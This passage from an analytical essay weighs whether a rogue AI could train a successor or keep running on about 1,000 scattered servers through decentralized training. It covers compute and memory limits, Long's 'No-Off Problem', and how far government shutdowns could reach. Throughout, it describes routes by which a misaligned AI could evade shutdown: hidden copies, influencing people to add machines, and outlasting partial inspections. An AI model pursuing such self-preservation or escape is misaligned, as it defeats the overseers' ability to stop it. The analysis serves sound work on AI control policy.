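| 1,000 scattered servers, after the penalty | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 70 times |
| Largest run of late 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10²⁷ | 700 times |

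The assumptions are fairly generous. INTELLECT-1 roughly matched the 40% assumed here, but Covenant-72B reached only half that, which would halve the result. Rahman's estimate of 15% efficiency for 625 sites would reduce the result to about 4 × 10²⁴, though it covers more kinds of loss than the replica penalty does.

The network would be tiny by the AI industry's standards. Its 8,000 chips would draw about 5.5 megawatts, based on Long's figure of 0.24 gigawatts for 350,000 H100s. A data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the total would be around 10 megawatts, less than 1% of the power for Colossus 2's computing equipment. The chips would make up about 0.05% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in December 2025, and about 0.02% of the likely stock a year later.

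Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's took. The scattered servers would complete the equivalent of a third of one run in the same time.

### Why the successor would probably be weaker

A rogue AI from a leading company in 2026 would probably come from a far larger training run than this. If it used the same methods to train a new model from scratch, the new model would be worse than the rogue AI itself. The 1,000 servers would take about 19 years to match Grok 4's training compute.

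Rahman argues that such long runs make no sense while the technology is improving, because a run that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. He puts the longest useful run at about four and a half months at the current pace of progress, or about two years if an international agreement slowed it. In two years, the servers could do the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

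Better methods could change this. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold per year. At those rates, the 100-day run could match a model like Grok 4 after one to four years of progress. An AI that is good at AI research could find some of the improvements itself. Barnett is especially worried about this because running copies of the model could be enough to make rapid progress. Running copies could therefore matter more than DiLoCo for training a successor, although testing new methods also requires chips.

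Memory is a further problem for the 1,000-server run. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, an eight-H100 server can train a model with at most 40 billion parameters. Rahman's model fits 91 billion parameters into 16 H100s, which implies about 45 billion for eight. Using 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a 40-billion-parameter model would require 115 trillion tokens, nearly 3,000 per parameter.

That uses the compute very inefficiently. In Rahman's model, a run with 51 times the ideal amount of data for its model size is only about 21% as efficient as an ideal run, and this run would have more than 100 times the ideal amount. Its 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then be equivalent to less than 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used ideally, or about three times the training compute of Covenant-72B. The AI would also struggle to find that much text. Rahman says that even tens of trillions of unique tokens are more than developers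 have so far assembled from the open web.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the computation would suit a model with about 480 billion parameters. Each replica would need 12 servers, so there would be 83 replicas, which would lower the replica penalty to about 2.4. But the servers in each group would have to exchange compressed activations over the internet. Rahman estimates, on cautious assumptions, that this causes a 44% loss for a model split into eight parts. If the loss compounds at the same rate, a model split into 12 parts would keep about 40% of the value, and the run would be worth roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pluralis-8B, the best precedent for training a split model over the internet, had less than a fiftieth as many parameters.

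### Kryś and colleagues on shutdown

Governments may want to be able to shut down an AI model that is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or being misused. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralized training could undermine this ability. In their view, governments keep it even after a model's parameters are published, because running the model at scale still takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford. But a true peer-to-peer network might train and run a model with nobody in charge and no obvious place to intervene, a problem they think AI agents make worse.

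A government that controls the large clusters can prevent a million copies from running, but by Barnett's figures it can't prevent a few from doing so. The off switch is already weak against a small number of copies, even if no one ever trains a model on a peer-to-peer network.

Kryś and colleagues also suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and good enough defenses exist. This is more reassuring about models that volunteers train from scratch than about a rogue AI, which would start with the parameters of a frontier model.

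*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from a critic named Mueller. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of all such infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. He may be right that no government could find every machine, but a government doesn't need to do that to keep a rogue AI small. The 1,000-server example would be far below the frontier even if authorities never found any of the servers, because it has too few chips.

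### Long's No-Off Problem

Long describes a related difficulty he calls the "No-Off Problem". He imagines a network in which people contribute machines to train and run a shared model and receive partial ownership in return. A few people can cut the power to a conventional data center, but Long's model would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online to hold it. Stopping it would require the participants to withdraw at about the same time.

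A capable model earns its owners money, so the more valuable it is, the more they would lose by leaving. Stopping it would also require newcomers to turn down the chance to join. If the model could influence people, it might persuade them to add more machines. Long considers this the most significant long-term risk of his approach.

One remedy he discusses is to sabotage the training run. If the network checks only a sample of the work and relies on financial penalties to deter cheating, outsiders could spend a lot of money to join repeatedly and contribute bad updates. Near-perfect checking would prevent this, and physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left. Sabotaging training also would not affect a finished model that is already running.

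Despite all this, Long argues that decentralized training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a short position paper, makes the same case. Long gives four main reasons:

- Developers would have less reason to race one another, because the largest models would need everyone's chips and would belong to everyone who contributed.
- Smaller countries and their citizens could help own and design the models they depend on.
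- The training data and methods would be public, so users could check for deliberately planted flaws.
- No participant could extract the full model, so nobody could secretly remove its safeguards.

The argument about racing depends on the network having more computing power than any company. Long expects it to have orders of magnitude more, which is unlikely this decade according to Epoch AI's forecast. If the network has less computing power than the leading companies, they can go on racing without it.

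Public training data would help researchers investigate a model, but they couldn't use it to determine what the model will do. Barnett writes that nobody currently knows, before a system is trained, what capabilities it will have. Shared ownership is a good way to counter the concentration of power, which Kryś and colleagues also list as a possible benefit of decentralization. But it doesn't make a misaligned model easier to stop, and might make it harder if the owners disagree.

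The proposal to make models impossible to extract is more relevant to shutdown. Authorities could stop such a model by shutting off every copy of one part, and nobody could restart it alone. They would be in a better position than if a rogue AI already had its complete parameters. Long presents impossibility of extraction as a requirement for future systems, and Pluralis itself held every part of Pluralis-8B.

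Long works for Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in this kind of training. His account of the danger is more convincing than his argument that the benefits outweigh it. The danger requires only a network that people don't want to leave, but that network would also have to outgrow the largest companies to deliver the main benefit.

### The balance between lawful developers and a rogue AI

Lawful developers can use all the same methods, usually more efficiently. A company that divides a run among eight large sites has a replica penalty of about 1.5, compared with 3.9 for 1,000 single servers. Each site can also hold much larger models than a single server can. With a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, the company's run would continue if authorities shut down one suspicious site as a precaution.

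Lawful developers also have far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, 625 times the 8,000 that the rogue AI has in the example. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or 8,000 about every nine hours.

This advantage disappears if authorities shut off the large sites without distinguishing between them. The next table shows how the rogue AI's share of the world's working AI chips changes if its 8,000 chips survive, based on the December 2025 stock.

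| Chips shut off | H100-equivalents left | Rogue AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 million | 0.05% |
| The five largest owners' 71% | 4.6 million | 0.2% |
| 99% | 157,000 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 15,700 | 51% |

The shutdown would take away the AI systems that people use for everything else, including any that help defend against the rogue AI. This would improve the rogue AI's relative position, though it wouldn't make the rogue AI itself more capable. Barnett expects such losses to do more harm as companies, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI. Lawful developers would also stop improving their models, while a rogue AI with 1,000 servers could keep slowly improving its own.

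More extreme measures would cause wider damage. Barnett describes a 2025 RAND report in which Vermeer considers shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might not work, for example because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

Authorities would therefore do much better to keep trusted sites running and cut off only the ones the rogue AI is using, but they would need to know which those are. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. If officials can't identify the sites the AI is using, they may have to choose between shutting off too little to stop it and shutting off so much that it harms everyone else.

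Rahman recommends that authorities inspect all suspected sites of a secret training run at the same time, because newer training methods keep working when individual sites drop out. A rogue AI that only needs to keep copies running could survive even a well-coordinated operation that missed a single server with enough memory to hold a copy.
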